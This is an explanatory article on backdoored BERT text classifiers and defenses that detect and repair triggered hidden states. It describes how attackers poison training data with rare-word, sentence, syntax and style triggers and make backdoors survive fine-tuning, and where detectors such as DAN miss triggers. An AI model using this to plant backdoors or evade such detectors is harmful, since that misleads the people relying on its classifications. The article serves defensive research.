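# Repairing hidden states in backdoored text classifiers by moving them toward clean feature statistics

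## What is a backdoored text classifier, and how is a defense against it judged?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. A backdoored text classifier does this normally unless the text contains a trigger, which is a word, sentence, style or sentence structure that an attacker chose in advance. It then returns the label the attacker wants, called the target label, whatever the text means. For example, a spammer who knows the trigger for a backdoored spam filter can add it to any message, and the filter will label it as not spam.

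One family of defenses uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes before producing a label, which tend to look unusual when a trigger is present. The defender measures how far a text's hidden states are from those of clean texts, then either rejects the text or moves the hidden states back toward clean values to restore the original label. Moving them back is called repair, or "purification" in most papers. Few text methods both score the hidden states and move them. The main one is *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

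### From a text to a label

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable weights. BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds a classification token (CLS) at the front. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers. The 12 layers then update these vectors in sequence, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from all the others, to its left and right. The CLS token doesn't stand for any word, so its vector gets its information about the text from the other tokens, which is also how a trigger can affect it from any position.

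Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, the paper behind a detector called DAN, define the hidden state of a text at a given layer as the CLS vector after that layer. One text therefore has 12 hidden states, or 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers in all. Only the last hidden state, h₁₂, goes directly into the label. For each class c the classifier holds 768 weights w(c) and a constant b(c), and computes a score:

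s(c) = w(c) · h₁₂ + b(c)

The dot means that the classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(s(c)) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, so anything that changes the label has to change h₁₂ first.

After its initial training on books and Wikipedia, BERT can fill in missing words but cannot classify anything. A developer turns it into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labeled examples. Devlin and colleagues note that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

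### How training plants the backdoor

The attacker takes some training examples whose true label is not the target label, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. The wording of each altered example still points to a different label, so the model can only predict the target label by associating it with the trigger, the one thing the altered examples all share. The ordinary examples preserve the model's normal behavior. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing* calls this a dirty-label attack, as opposed to a clean-label attack, in which every altered example keeps a correct label.

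Yi and colleagues poison 20% of the training set, or about 1,384 sentences in a set of 6,920. This share is high, but an attacker who trains the model and hands over only the finished model has little reason to keep it low, since nobody else inspects the data.

Attacks also work when a much smaller share of the training data is poisoned. Dai and Chen (2019) introduced sentence triggers in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, using an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. They inserted sentences such as "I watched this 3D movie" at random positions in negative film reviews and relabeled the reviews as positive. With 100 altered reviews among 10,000, a 15-word trigger sentence made the model classify about 95% of negative test reviews as positive, and a five-word one about 82%. With 2% of the reviews poisoned, the success rate exceeded 96%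 for every trigger length. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within about a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's 84.5%.

Rare-word triggers in pretrained models go back to *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020). Their attacker publishes a poisoned pretrained model, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data, which could erase the backdoor. They chose the strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and would also appear in the victim's data, where fine-tuning would overwrite its effect. To make the backdoor last, they replaced the trigger's starting vector with the average of the vectors for ten words typical of the target label (such as "great" for positive sentiment) and adjusted the training to reduce the conflict between poisoning and later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning,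 the trigger flipped 100% of negative sentences to positive, and clean accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. In one case, where the attacker had only a different set of film reviews to poison with, plain poisoning flipped 14.5% of the sentences and the full method still flipped all of them.

Tests of hidden-state repair mainly use two kinds of trigger, rare words and sentences. Yi and colleagues insert "cf", "mn", "bb" or "tq" as the rare word and "I watch this 3D movie" as the sentence. Papers often call the rare-word attack BadNets, after an earlier attack on image classifiers, and the sentence attack AddSent.

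*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced syntax triggers, in which the attacker rewrites a text to fit a rare sentence pattern. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". With style triggers, from *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi and co-authors, 2021), the attacker rewrites the text in a recognizable style, usually that of the Bible.

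The selection has hardly changed since. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses both kinds of rewriting. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the same syntax pattern, and it poisons 10% of the non-target examples.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender in this research receives a finished model of unknown origin. Yi and colleagues assume that the defender has neither the training data nor any record of training, and does not know the trigger or the target label. The defender can inspect all of the model's internal numbers and has a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted, trigger-free examples. The defender can use the clean set to record what ordinary hidden states look like, but testing the model on it will not expose the backdoor, because the model behaves normally without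 a trigger.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a defense that flags triggered inputs and then retrains the model to forget the backdoor, makes nearly the same assumptions. Chen and colleagues also assume that the user has one label worth protecting, such as "not spam", and that the attacker very likely chose the same one. This is reasonable for a spam filter, but it is harder to say which topic an attacker would want in a news classifier with four topics.

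The "small" validation sets that Yi and colleagues use contain about 1,000 to 12,000 texts and come from the same source as the test texts. A company with only a few hundred examples, or with examples from a slightly different field, would have a less accurate estimate of what is normal.

### The datasets

Yi and colleagues test on four collections of short English texts:

- SST-2 holds single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, about 19 words long on average. The target label is positive.
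- YELP holds customer reviews from the site of that name, also positive or negative, at about 29 words. The target label is again positive.
- HSOL is a hate-speech collection with toxic and non-toxic texts of about 14 words. The target label is non-toxic, so the backdoor lets abuse past a filter.
- AG's News holds news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), at about 38 words. Yi and colleagues use sports as the target label, whereas Hu and colleagues use world.

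AG's News is by far the largest of the four datasets, with 108,000 training texts compared with roughly 7,000 for SST-2. It is also the only one with more than two labels.

### Counting what a defense gets right

A hypothetical test set has 400 news items, 100 per topic, and the target label is sports. The experimenter runs all 400 unaltered through the defended model. For the attack test, the experimenter adds the trigger to the 300 items on other topics and leaves out the 100 sports items, because labeling those "sports" is correct. Suppose the defense flags 20 of the clean items and 285 of the triggered ones, and tries to repair everything it flags.

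| Metric | Count in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (CACC) | 372 of 400 clean items receive their true topic | 93% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 24 of 300 triggered items receive "sports" | 8% |
| Poisoned accuracy (PACC) | 240 of 300 triggered items receive their true topic | 80% |
| False rejection rate (FRR) | the detector wrongly flags 20 of 400 clean items | 5% |
| False acceptance rate (FAR) | the detector misses 15 of 300 triggered items | 5% |
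| AUROC | the triggered item scores as more suspicious in 117,600 of 120,000 clean–triggered pairs | 98% |

The detector missed 15 of the 24 successful attacks. It caught the other nine, but the classifier still labeled them "sports" after the repair.

FRR and FAR depend on where the defender sets the threshold for suspicion. A stricter threshold catches more triggered texts but also flags more clean ones. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a detector that guesses at random would score 50%. The defender can set the threshold without having seen a trigger, by choosing the value that flags a fixed share of the clean set. Chen and colleagues allow 5%. Yi and colleagues allow 20%, reasoning that false alarms do less harm because their defense repairs flagged texts rather than discarding them.

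The two error rates are easy to misread because papers define them differently. Chen and colleagues compute them only over texts that the model gives the protected label, which excludes triggered texts on which the attack failed. Hu and colleagues swap the two definitions in their appendix, but their threshold (5% of clean texts flagged) and their results fit the usual definitions.

With no defense in place, the two main attacks on BERT gave Yi and colleagues these figures, in percent:

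| Dataset | Rare word: clean accuracy | Rare word: attack success | Sentence: clean accuracy | Sentence: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.23 | 100.00 | 90.66 | 100.00 |
| YELP | 95.10 | 100.00 | 95.10 | 100.00 |
| HSOL | 95.25 | 99.91 | 94.81 | 100.00 |
| AG's News | 94.42 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 100.00 |

Across the four datasets and four attacks, the backdoored models average 93.5% clean accuracy, compared with 94.3% for models without a backdoor, a difference that a user would be unlikely to notice. Hu and colleagues planted the same two backdoors in BERT and three other models, two of them with about three billion weights, and attack success never fell below 99.8%.

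### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

In the example, 24 triggered items received "sports" and 240 received their true topic. The other 36 received a wrong third topic, so the attack failed on them but the user still got the wrong label. A defense that labeled every triggered business story "world" would reduce attack success to 0%, but poisoned accuracy would also be 0%. Attack success measures only how often triggered items get the attacker's target label, so correct labels must be counted separately to tell whether the repair restored them.

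The problem disappears with two labels. A triggered negative review is classified either as negative, which is correct, or as positive, which is a success for the attacker, so poisoned accuracy and attack success must add up to 100%. They do in Yi and colleagues' results for their defense against rare words on SST-2 (81.14 and 18.86). Their row for syntax triggers on SST-2 has 51.21 in both columns, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint. On AG's News, the rates after repair are 86.51% and 7.89% for rare words, which leaves 5.6% of the triggered items assigned to a topic that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. For syntax triggers, that share is nearly 16%. Hu and colleagues report attack success and clean accuracy but not poisoned accuracy, which readers can calculate from attack success on SST-2 but couldn't on AG's News.

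Another weakness of attack success is that some triggered texts would receive the target label even from a model with no backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained clean and poisoned versions of the same models and tested both on the same triggered texts. On SST-2, the clean BERT model gave the target label to 8.92% of texts with rare-word triggers, 25.46% of syntax rewrites and 79.98% of Bible-style rewrites. Some rewritten sentences were unlike the training data, and others had changed in meaning so that the target label was now correct. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's, which lowers the score from 100 to about 91 points for rare words and from 95 to about 15 for the Bible style.

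Yi and colleagues ran a similar check, measuring how often clean models give triggered texts their true label. The rate was 90.24% for rare words on SST-2, which agrees well with Shen and colleagues. For the Bible style it was 80.37%, so fewer than 20% of the texts went to the target label, whereas Shen and colleagues found almost 80%. Different rewriting settings might explain part of this gap, but it is wide enough that the strength of style triggers remains uncertain.

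The clean-model figures also give a realistic ceiling for repair. An inserted sentence changes a text slightly even without a backdoor, and clean models correctly labeled only 81.58% of the SST-2 sentences containing "I watch this 3D movie". A repair that reached 81% poisoned accuracy there would have removed nearly all the damage the backdoor caused.

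## Why do triggered inputs produce unusual hidden states?

Hidden-state defenses work only if triggered texts produce different hidden states from clean texts. Researchers first measured this difference in image models. In backdoored text classifiers, the difference is large in the middle layers, but in the first and last layers it depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. The usual explanation is that the model must represent the trigger strongly enough to override the rest of the input, although the evidence for this in text classifiers is indirect.

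### Early evidence from image models

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They added a small mark, sometimes a single pixel, to a few hundred training images of one class, such as planes, and relabeled them as another, such as birds. The images labeled "bird" then included 5,000 clean images and a few hundred poisoned ones. The two groups overlapped in raw pixels, because ordinary images differ from each other far more than the mark changes them, but they separated in the vectors from a late layer of the trained network.

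Poisoned and clean examples were clearly separated only along the direction in which examples with one label vary most, so Tran and colleagues used that direction. The vectors overlapped substantially in length and in position along a randomly chosen direction. Adding poisoned planes labeled as birds to the clean birds hardly changed the length of the average vector (from 78.75 to 78.86), but it raised the top singular value, which measures the spread along the direction of most variation, by 35%. For cars labeled as cats, the top singular value rose by 85%. Tran and colleagues called this trace a spectral signature.

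They also proved a condition under which the method must work. Suppose that poisoned examples make up a share ε of those with the label, and that neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. The direction of greatest spread then separates the groups, with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side, whenever

‖μ(clean) − μ(poisoned)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where each μ is the average vector of a group. With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, ε is 1/11, so the averages must be at least √66, or about eight, standard deviations apart. Groups that are closer together may still separate, but the proof doesn't cover them.

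This method needs the poisoned training examples, so a defender who has only the finished model must instead compare each new text with clean ones.

### Separation by layer in BERT

Chen and colleagues made this comparison at every layer of backdoored BERT classifiers for SST-2, with "positive" as the target label. They measured how far each text's hidden state was from the nearest class centroid, in units of how much clean data varies, and calculated the AUROC for six attacks:

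- The rare-word and sentence attacks poison the training data in the usual way.
- RIPPLES is the full method of Kurita and colleagues, which also replaces the trigger's starting vector.
- Layerwise poisoning trains every layer to respond to the trigger.
- Embedding poisoning changes only the trigger word's starting vector.
- Data-free embedding poisoning does the same without using data from the classifier's task.

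The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Layer | Rare word | Sentence | RIPPLES | Layerwise | Embedding | Data-free embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.47 | 49.96 | 50.57 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 54.21 |
| 2 | 53.97 | 36.58 | 49.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 55.49 |
| 3 | 59.11 | 49.06 | 52.36 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.28 |
| 4 | 81.53 | 44.24 | 52.21 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 70.86 |
| 5 | 95.64 | 52.43 | 62.36 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 81.22 |
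| 6 | 93.25 | 89.72 | 99.23 | 100.00 | 99.94 | 99.01 |
| 7 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 98.27 | 99.99 | 99.76 | 99.75 |
| 8 | 100.00 | 99.37 | 99.02 | 99.92 | 99.13 | 99.59 |
| 9 | 100.00 | 99.65 | 97.77 | 99.25 | 99.84 | 99.85 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 84.77 | 97.25 | 96.93 | 99.74 |
| 11 | 100.00 | 98.34 | 82.51 | 95.68 | 93.64 | 99.68 |
| 12 | 99.95 | 75.21 | 51.79 | 86.20 | 78.61 | 78.51 |

Detection of rare-word triggers is close to chance in the first three layers, but triggered and clean texts are fully separable from layer 7 onward. Hu and colleagues saw a similar change when they plotted the states of a BERT model with the same kind of trigger. Clean and triggered texts were mixed together at layer 1 and formed distinct clusters at layer 5. Sentence triggers become detectable in later layers. At layer 2 their AUROC is only 37%, so reviews containing the trigger sentence were usually closer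 to a clean centroid than clean reviews were.

Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's later layers, which fits the late appearance of the unusual hidden states. They compared the CLS vectors of triggered texts with those of the same texts with a meaningless string in place of the trigger. The vectors were similar in the early layers under a simpler version of RIPPLES, but differed from the start under their own layerwise attack, which computes the training error at every layer.

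Embedding poisoning can also be detected from layer 1, presumably because the trigger's altered starting vector is itself unusual. RIPPLES and the data-free attack alter this vector too, but detection of both is near chance in the first two layers. For RIPPLES, a likely reason is that the new vector is an average of the vectors for ordinary positive words and so resembles them. The reason is less clear for the data-free attack.

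### Why the last layer can look normal

At layer 12, the AUROC falls below 87% for every attack except the rare-word one, and it is almost back to chance for RIPPLES. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that used only this layer, with a threshold that flags 5% of clean validation texts. It missed 0.03% of texts with rare-word triggers, but 89% of those with sentence triggers, 89% under RIPPLES and 100% under embedding poisoning.

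The last figure is consistent with the attack's AUROC of 79% because the triggered states were farther out than most clean states but not as far out as the most unusual 5%. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector with a strict threshold will catch anything.

The way a classifier chooses its label helps explain the overlap. With two labels, the choice depends only on the difference between their scores:

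s(positive) − s(negative) = (w(positive) − w(negative)) · h₁₂ + b(positive) − b(negative)

If the difference is above zero, the classifier labels the text positive. Only one direction in the 768-dimensional space affects this difference, and training pushes both genuine positive reviews and triggered negative ones toward its positive end. The two groups can therefore become similar by the last layer, but they can also remain different in the other 767 perpendicular directions, which don't affect the label. Rare-word triggers evidently keep the groups apart in those directions, while RIPPLES leaves very little separation that the distance can detect.

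Image models show the same pattern. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's features and the target class's centroid. In the second half of the network, the features of genuine target-class images began moving toward the centroid before those of triggered images did. The gap was widest at what they call a critical layer. After that layer, the features of triggered images moved closer too, and for a simple patch trigger the two groups looked similar in the last feature layer.

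The choice of layer made a large difference to detection in tests by Jebreel and colleagues. On a traffic-sign dataset, an older method that clusters last-layer features detected an average of 25% of triggered images across six attacks. Their method, which adds up the similarities from three later layers, detected all of them while wrongly flagging 5.9% of clean images.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in a generative language model, where a trigger switches the output from English to French. Simple classifiers trained to read the language from the hidden states still identified the triggered text as English through the middle and late layers. The trigger's signal lay in a direction perpendicular to the one that normally represents the language. The last layer then converted this signal into French output, just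 as it does with the signal from real French text. If BERT classifiers work similarly, triggered inputs would have unusual hidden states in the middle layers but could resemble clean inputs by the last layer.

However, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that triggered inputs to generative models form clearly separate clusters even in the final layer. Classifiers possibly differ because the target label already has many genuine examples, whose hidden states the triggered ones can join. A backdoored generative model may produce output that clean prompts rarely call for, so there is no large group of clean states to join.

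### Changes in individual neurons

A distance combines all the numbers in a hidden state, so it doesn't show which of them changed. Yi and colleagues looked at each number separately, calling it a neuron. They plotted the values of two neurons at layer 8 of a BERT model with a rare-word backdoor, using SST-2 test texts with and without the trigger. One neuron had almost the same distribution of values in both cases, while the other's distribution shifted when the trigger was present. They conclude that triggers change the values of specific backdoor-related neurons and leave unrelated ones almost unchanged.

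If the trigger shifts only some neurons, a defense can correct those and leave the rest of the text's information intact. But the two-neuron example doesn't show how many of the model's 9,216 neurons drift or whether those neurons also carry information about the text.

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) bases an image defense on a similar pattern. Triggered images produced high values on the neurons most strongly correlated with the backdoor. A small added layer suppressed these values while leaving the features of clean images largely unchanged.

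### The proposed explanation

Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. The prediction for an ordinary review depends on many words that may point in different directions, but the trigger in a poisoned review always means "positive", so the model can reduce its training error by responding to it strongly.

The response also has to outweigh the text's real meaning. Suppose the score difference defined above ranges from −1 for mildly negative reviews to −6 for the harshest. A trigger that adds 3 would flip the mild reviews but not the harsh ones. To reach the nearly 100% success these attacks achieve, the trigger has to add more than 6.

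Triggered inputs produce unusual hidden states partly because the model has to keep the trigger distinct from ordinary wording. If common words produced the same internal signal, they would activate the backdoor too, and clean accuracy would fall. A large shift alone doesn't make a hidden state unusual, since it could move the state of a negative review among those of genuine positive reviews.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes a related argument about a model's weights. Some changes to the weights quickly worsen predictions on clean data, while others hardly affect them. A backdoor that relied on the harmful changes would reduce clean accuracy and probably be noticed, so a hidden one must mostly use the changes that hardly affect clean predictions. The paper confirms this in a toy model. Because the argument concerns weights,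 it supports the explanation but doesn't prove that hidden states must become unusual.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a mathematical example of how training can produce a trigger detector. They analyze a model with a single adjustable feature:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second responds to the input's component along the direction u, and β sets its strength. Training sets β to zero unless the data is poisoned and u overlaps with the trigger's direction, in which case the second term acts as a trigger detector. Because the term is squared, doubling the component along u quadruples the response. The formulas hold for any fixed u, but Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction that overlaps most with the trigger, to represent a network that has learned its features. When they trained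 u along with everything else, the overlap reached 60% to 95% of its maximum.

This makes the explanation more plausible, but a one-feature model is far simpler than BERT. Chen et al. and Yi et al. both describe their arguments as empirical and say the underlying mechanism needs further study.

### When separation is weaker

The explanation assumes that the trigger alone predicts the label. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested image attacks for which this isn't true. In an all-to-all attack, each triggered image receives the label of the class after its own, so the network still has to recognize what the image shows. The equivalent in a two-label text classifier would be a trigger that makes the classifier label positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive.

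On CIFAR-10, the success rate of ordinary single-target attacks rose toward 100% within the first ten passes through the training data. The success rate of all-to-all attacks stayed below clean accuracy, which suggests these backdoors were harder to learn than the ordinary task. They were also harder to see in the hidden states. With a patch trigger, clean and triggered images separated in shallow and middle layers but mixed again in deeper ones. With a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, the two groups hardly separated in most layers.

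Hou and colleagues judged this from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences in the full space, so their result is less precise than Chen and colleagues' measurements. It doesn't contradict the strong separation found in the text attacks described above, because those attacks all use a single target label. But it does mean that the separation may not extend to every kind of backdoor.

How well triggered inputs separate from clean ones also depends on the model. When Hu and colleagues tested DAN against rare-word triggers on SST-2, its AUROC was 91% on BERT and 62% on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

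## How is a hidden state scored as suspicious?

A detector turns a text's hidden states into a single score and flags the text when the score crosses a threshold. The defender has to base both the score and the threshold on the clean set. Three detectors work this way. DAN and the detector in DUP measure how far a text's hidden states lie from those of clean texts, while NAS, the detector in BadActs, counts how many neurons have values within their usual range.

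### DAN's distance at one layer

DAN first needs a description of clean hidden states at every layer. Chen and colleagues use 80% of the clean set to calculate a centroid for each class and a covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 768 numbers varies around the centroids and which of them vary together. The distance of a new text x at layer i is then

Mᵢ(x) = the smallest value, over all classes j, of (hᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (hᵢ(x) − cᵢⱼ)

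where hᵢ(x) is the text's hidden state, cᵢⱼ is the centroid of class j and Σᵢ is the covariance matrix. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid. The inverse matrix Σᵢ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where clean texts hardly vary. DAN uses the nearest centroid because a clean text has to resemble only one class.

All classes share one covariance matrix, since a small clean set leaves few examples per class. Chen and colleagues also tried a separate matrix for each class and saw no significant change in detection.

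A layer with two features instead of 768 shows how the distance works. Suppose clean negative reviews have their centroid at (−2, 0) and clean positive reviews at (2, 0). Within each class the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. A triggered negative review sits at (−2, 4). Its squared distances are:

- to the negative centroid: 0²/1 + 4²/0.25 = 64
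- to the positive centroid: 4²/1 + 4²/0.25 = 80

The review's squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 64. For clean reviews, the squared distance from their own centroid averages 2, because each feature contributes 1 on average. Ordinary distance would be less informative because it would not distinguish this review from one at (−6, 0). Both are four units from the negative centroid, but the second has a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 16, because clean reviews vary more in the first feature.

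### Combining the layers

Because the best layer for detection depends on the attack, DAN uses all 12. Their distances are on different scales, and a layer with large numbers could swamp the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the distances of the remaining 20% of the clean set and use their mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ at each layer to put all layers on the same scale:

normalized distance = (Mᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

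If the held-out clean reviews in the example had a mean distance of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the triggered review's normalized distance would be (64 − 2)/2 = 31. DAN's final score is the largest of the 12 normalized distances. The threshold is the value that flags 5% of clean validation texts.

Taking the maximum across layers preserves a signal that appears in only one layer. If a trigger raises the normalized distance to 6 at one layer and leaves it at 0 at the other 11 layers, the maximum is 6 but the mean is only 0.5, which many clean texts could reach.

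Chen and colleagues tested these choices on BERT and SST-2. The table gives the false acceptance rate, in percent, for four of the attacks described earlier.

| Score | Rare word | Sentence | RIPPLES | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, normalized (DAN) | 0.00 | 0.27 | 2.80 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Maximum, not normalized | 0.00 | 0.16 | 6.37 | 0.00 | 1.63 |
| Mean, normalized | 0.00 | 4.89 | 28.45 | 0.00 | 8.34 |
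| Mean, not normalized | 0.00 | 0.33 | 19.17 | 0.00 | 4.88 |
| Layer 6 only | 12.80 | 76.77 | 3.02 | 0.03 | 23.16 |
| Layer 12 only | 0.03 | 88.69 | 89.49 | 100.00 | 69.55 |

Using several layers clearly matters most. The evidence for normalization is much weaker. Normalization improves DAN's results when it takes the maximum across layers but worsens them when it takes the mean. The improvement comes entirely from RIPPLES, where Chen and colleagues saw the size of the hidden states fluctuate most from layer to layer. Without normalization, layers with large distances dominate the mean, and in these models those layers may have been the informative ones.

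Anyone who reruns DAN with the example command in Chen and colleagues' published code would test a weaker detector, because the command uses the normalized mean, which missed 8.34% of triggered texts, instead of the maximum. The instructions list only "mean" and "min" as options, but "min" would match the paper's maximum if the program stores distances as negative numbers.

A good score can also fail if its threshold is badly set. When Hu and colleagues ran DAN on AG's News with syntax triggers, its AUROC was at least 99.89% on all four of their models, yet it flagged every clean text. An AUROC that high means some threshold would have separated clean from poisoned texts almost perfectly, but the one used was far too low, for reasons Hu and colleagues don't explain.

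### Too few clean texts for the covariance matrix

DAN's distance uses the inverse of a 768 × 768 covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct entries. Chen and colleagues list the SST-2 clean set as about 1,000 texts, so roughly 800 are available to estimate those entries.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain why this is a problem. The ordinary covariance matrix has no inverse if there are more dimensions than examples. If there are somewhat fewer dimensions than examples, it can be inverted, but doing so greatly magnifies the estimation errors. DAN uses only slightly more texts (800) than dimensions (768).

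The estimated covariance matrix systematically overstates the largest variances and understates the smallest. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so the understated variances distort it most, making ordinary deviations in those directions look extreme.

The effect can be very large. For normally distributed data, the 800 texts used to estimate the matrix would have an average squared distance of 768 from their own centroids. New clean texts from the same source would average about 21,000, or 28 times as much. If the matrix were estimated from 9,600 texts, which is 80% of the clean set for AG's News, the average for new texts would be only about 9% higher than for the texts used to estimate it.

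This is why DAN needs its held-out 20%. Chen and colleagues report that calculating μᵢ and σᵢ from the same texts as the covariance matrix made the false rejection rate on test texts differ from the rate on validation texts. Holding out texts corrects the scale of the distances but can't remove the noise. Directions with badly understated variances still dominate the total, so a trigger that moves the hidden state in another direction affects the score less than it should.

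The SST-2 clean set may be even smaller than 1,000. Hu and colleagues list 6,900 training, 800 clean and 1,800 test texts, and Chen and colleagues' figures of 7,000, 1,000 and 2,000 look like the same split, rounded. If so, 80% of the clean set would be about 640 to 700 texts, fewer than the 768 dimensions, and the covariance matrix would have no inverse. Software can still compute a distance with a pseudo-inverse, but this ignores every direction in which the sample doesn't vary, so a trigger that moved the hidden state in one of those directions would add nothing to the distance.

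The claim that this problem causes DAN to miss triggers is an inference, with some support from Hu and colleagues' reruns. Averaged over four attacks and four models, DAN's AUROC was 74% on SST-2 (about 800 clean texts), 86% on YELP (3,000) and 92% on AG's News (12,000). But the datasets also differ in other ways, including text length and number of labels. Chen and colleagues obtained very low miss rates on SST-2 with a similarly small clean set, so the size of the clean set can't be the whole explanation. Neither team reports a direct test, which would run DAN on the same models with clean sets of different sizes or with a more stable covariance estimate.

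### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Shrinkage is a standard way to make the estimate more stable. Ledoit and Wolf replace the sample covariance matrix S with a weighted average:

S* = ρmI + (1 − ρ)S

Here m is the average variance over all directions and I is the identity matrix, so mI describes data that varies equally in every direction. The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage moves every estimated variance toward the average, which raises the smallest and lowers the largest. Any ρ above zero also makes the matrix invertible, even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

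The best weight balances two errors:

ρ = β² / (α² + β²)

β² is the expected squared error of the sample matrix, and α² is the squared difference between the true matrix and mI. A small sample makes β² large and therefore calls for more shrinkage. The true matrix is unknown, so Ledoit and Wolf estimate ρ from the data. They prove that this makes no difference in the limit as the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together. In their simulations, about 20 of each were enough for the result to hold approximately.

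In the two-feature example, suppose a small sample gives the second feature a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25. A clean review half a unit from its centroid in that feature then contributes 25 to the squared distance instead of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the variance becomes 0.1 × 0.505 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0595, and the contribution falls to about 4.

If the original variance estimate of 0.25 was correct, shrinkage would raise it to 0.2875 and lower the triggered review's squared distance from 64 to about 56, making the trigger harder to detect. A trigger is easiest to detect in directions where clean texts hardly vary, and shrinkage reduces the weight of those directions.

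### DUP's detector

Hu and colleagues include shrinkage in DUP. They use half of the clean set to calculate the score and the other half to set the threshold. On SST-2 this leaves about 400 texts for estimating a 768 × 768 covariance matrix, too few for the matrix to have an ordinary inverse without shrinkage. They call their estimate a "shrunk covariance", which is also the name of a method in the Python library scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation*, the user of that method chooses the amount of shrinkage rather than calculating it from the data as Ledoit and Wolf do. Hu and colleagues don't give the amount they used.

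DUP also replaces DAN's class centroids with one centroid for all clean texts. In the two-feature example, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, this centroid is (0, 0). The first feature's variance rises from 1 to 5 because it includes the gap between the classes. The triggered review's squared distance is 2²/5 + 4²/0.25 = 64.8, almost the same as before, and DUP takes the square root of this, about 8. But a state at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, would have a squared distance of 4 under DAN and zero under DUP, so DUP would treat it as perfectly normal even though it belongs to neither class.

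#### Choosing three layers

DUP measures this distance at only three layers, which it chooses with the Calinski-Harabasz score. For n clean texts in C classes, the score is

CH = [B / (C − 1)] / [W / (n − C)]

where B measures how far the class centroids are from the overall centroid, counting each class in proportion to its size, and W measures how far texts are from their own class centroid. In the example, B is 4 per review and W is 1.25 per review, a ratio of 3.2. If another layer had the same variances but centroids at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the ratio would be 0.8, so DUP would prefer the first layer. It then averages the distances from the three highest-scoring layers.

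DUP has to choose layers using only clean texts, so it picks those that separate the classes well, relying on the observation that these layers also reveal triggers. The RIPPLES attack could be an exception. It was almost undetectable at layer 12, so if class separation is strongest in the last few layers, DUP could choose some of the worst layers for detecting it. Hu and colleagues tested rare-word, sentence, style and syntax triggers but not RIPPLES.

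#### Changes between layers

DUP adds a second score based on how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. For BERT, Hu and colleagues subtract each layer's hidden state from the next one's, which gives 11 vectors of change. They put the vectors in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how much the changes extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The score is

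SS = largest singular value / sum of all singular values

SS would be 1 if all 11 changes pointed the same way, and 1/11 (about 0.09) if they were equally long and perpendicular to each other. Hu and colleagues suggest that a trigger makes one direction dominate and so raises SS. They took the idea from Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures, which are based on a common direction among many training examples at one layer, but DUP applies it across the layers for a single text.

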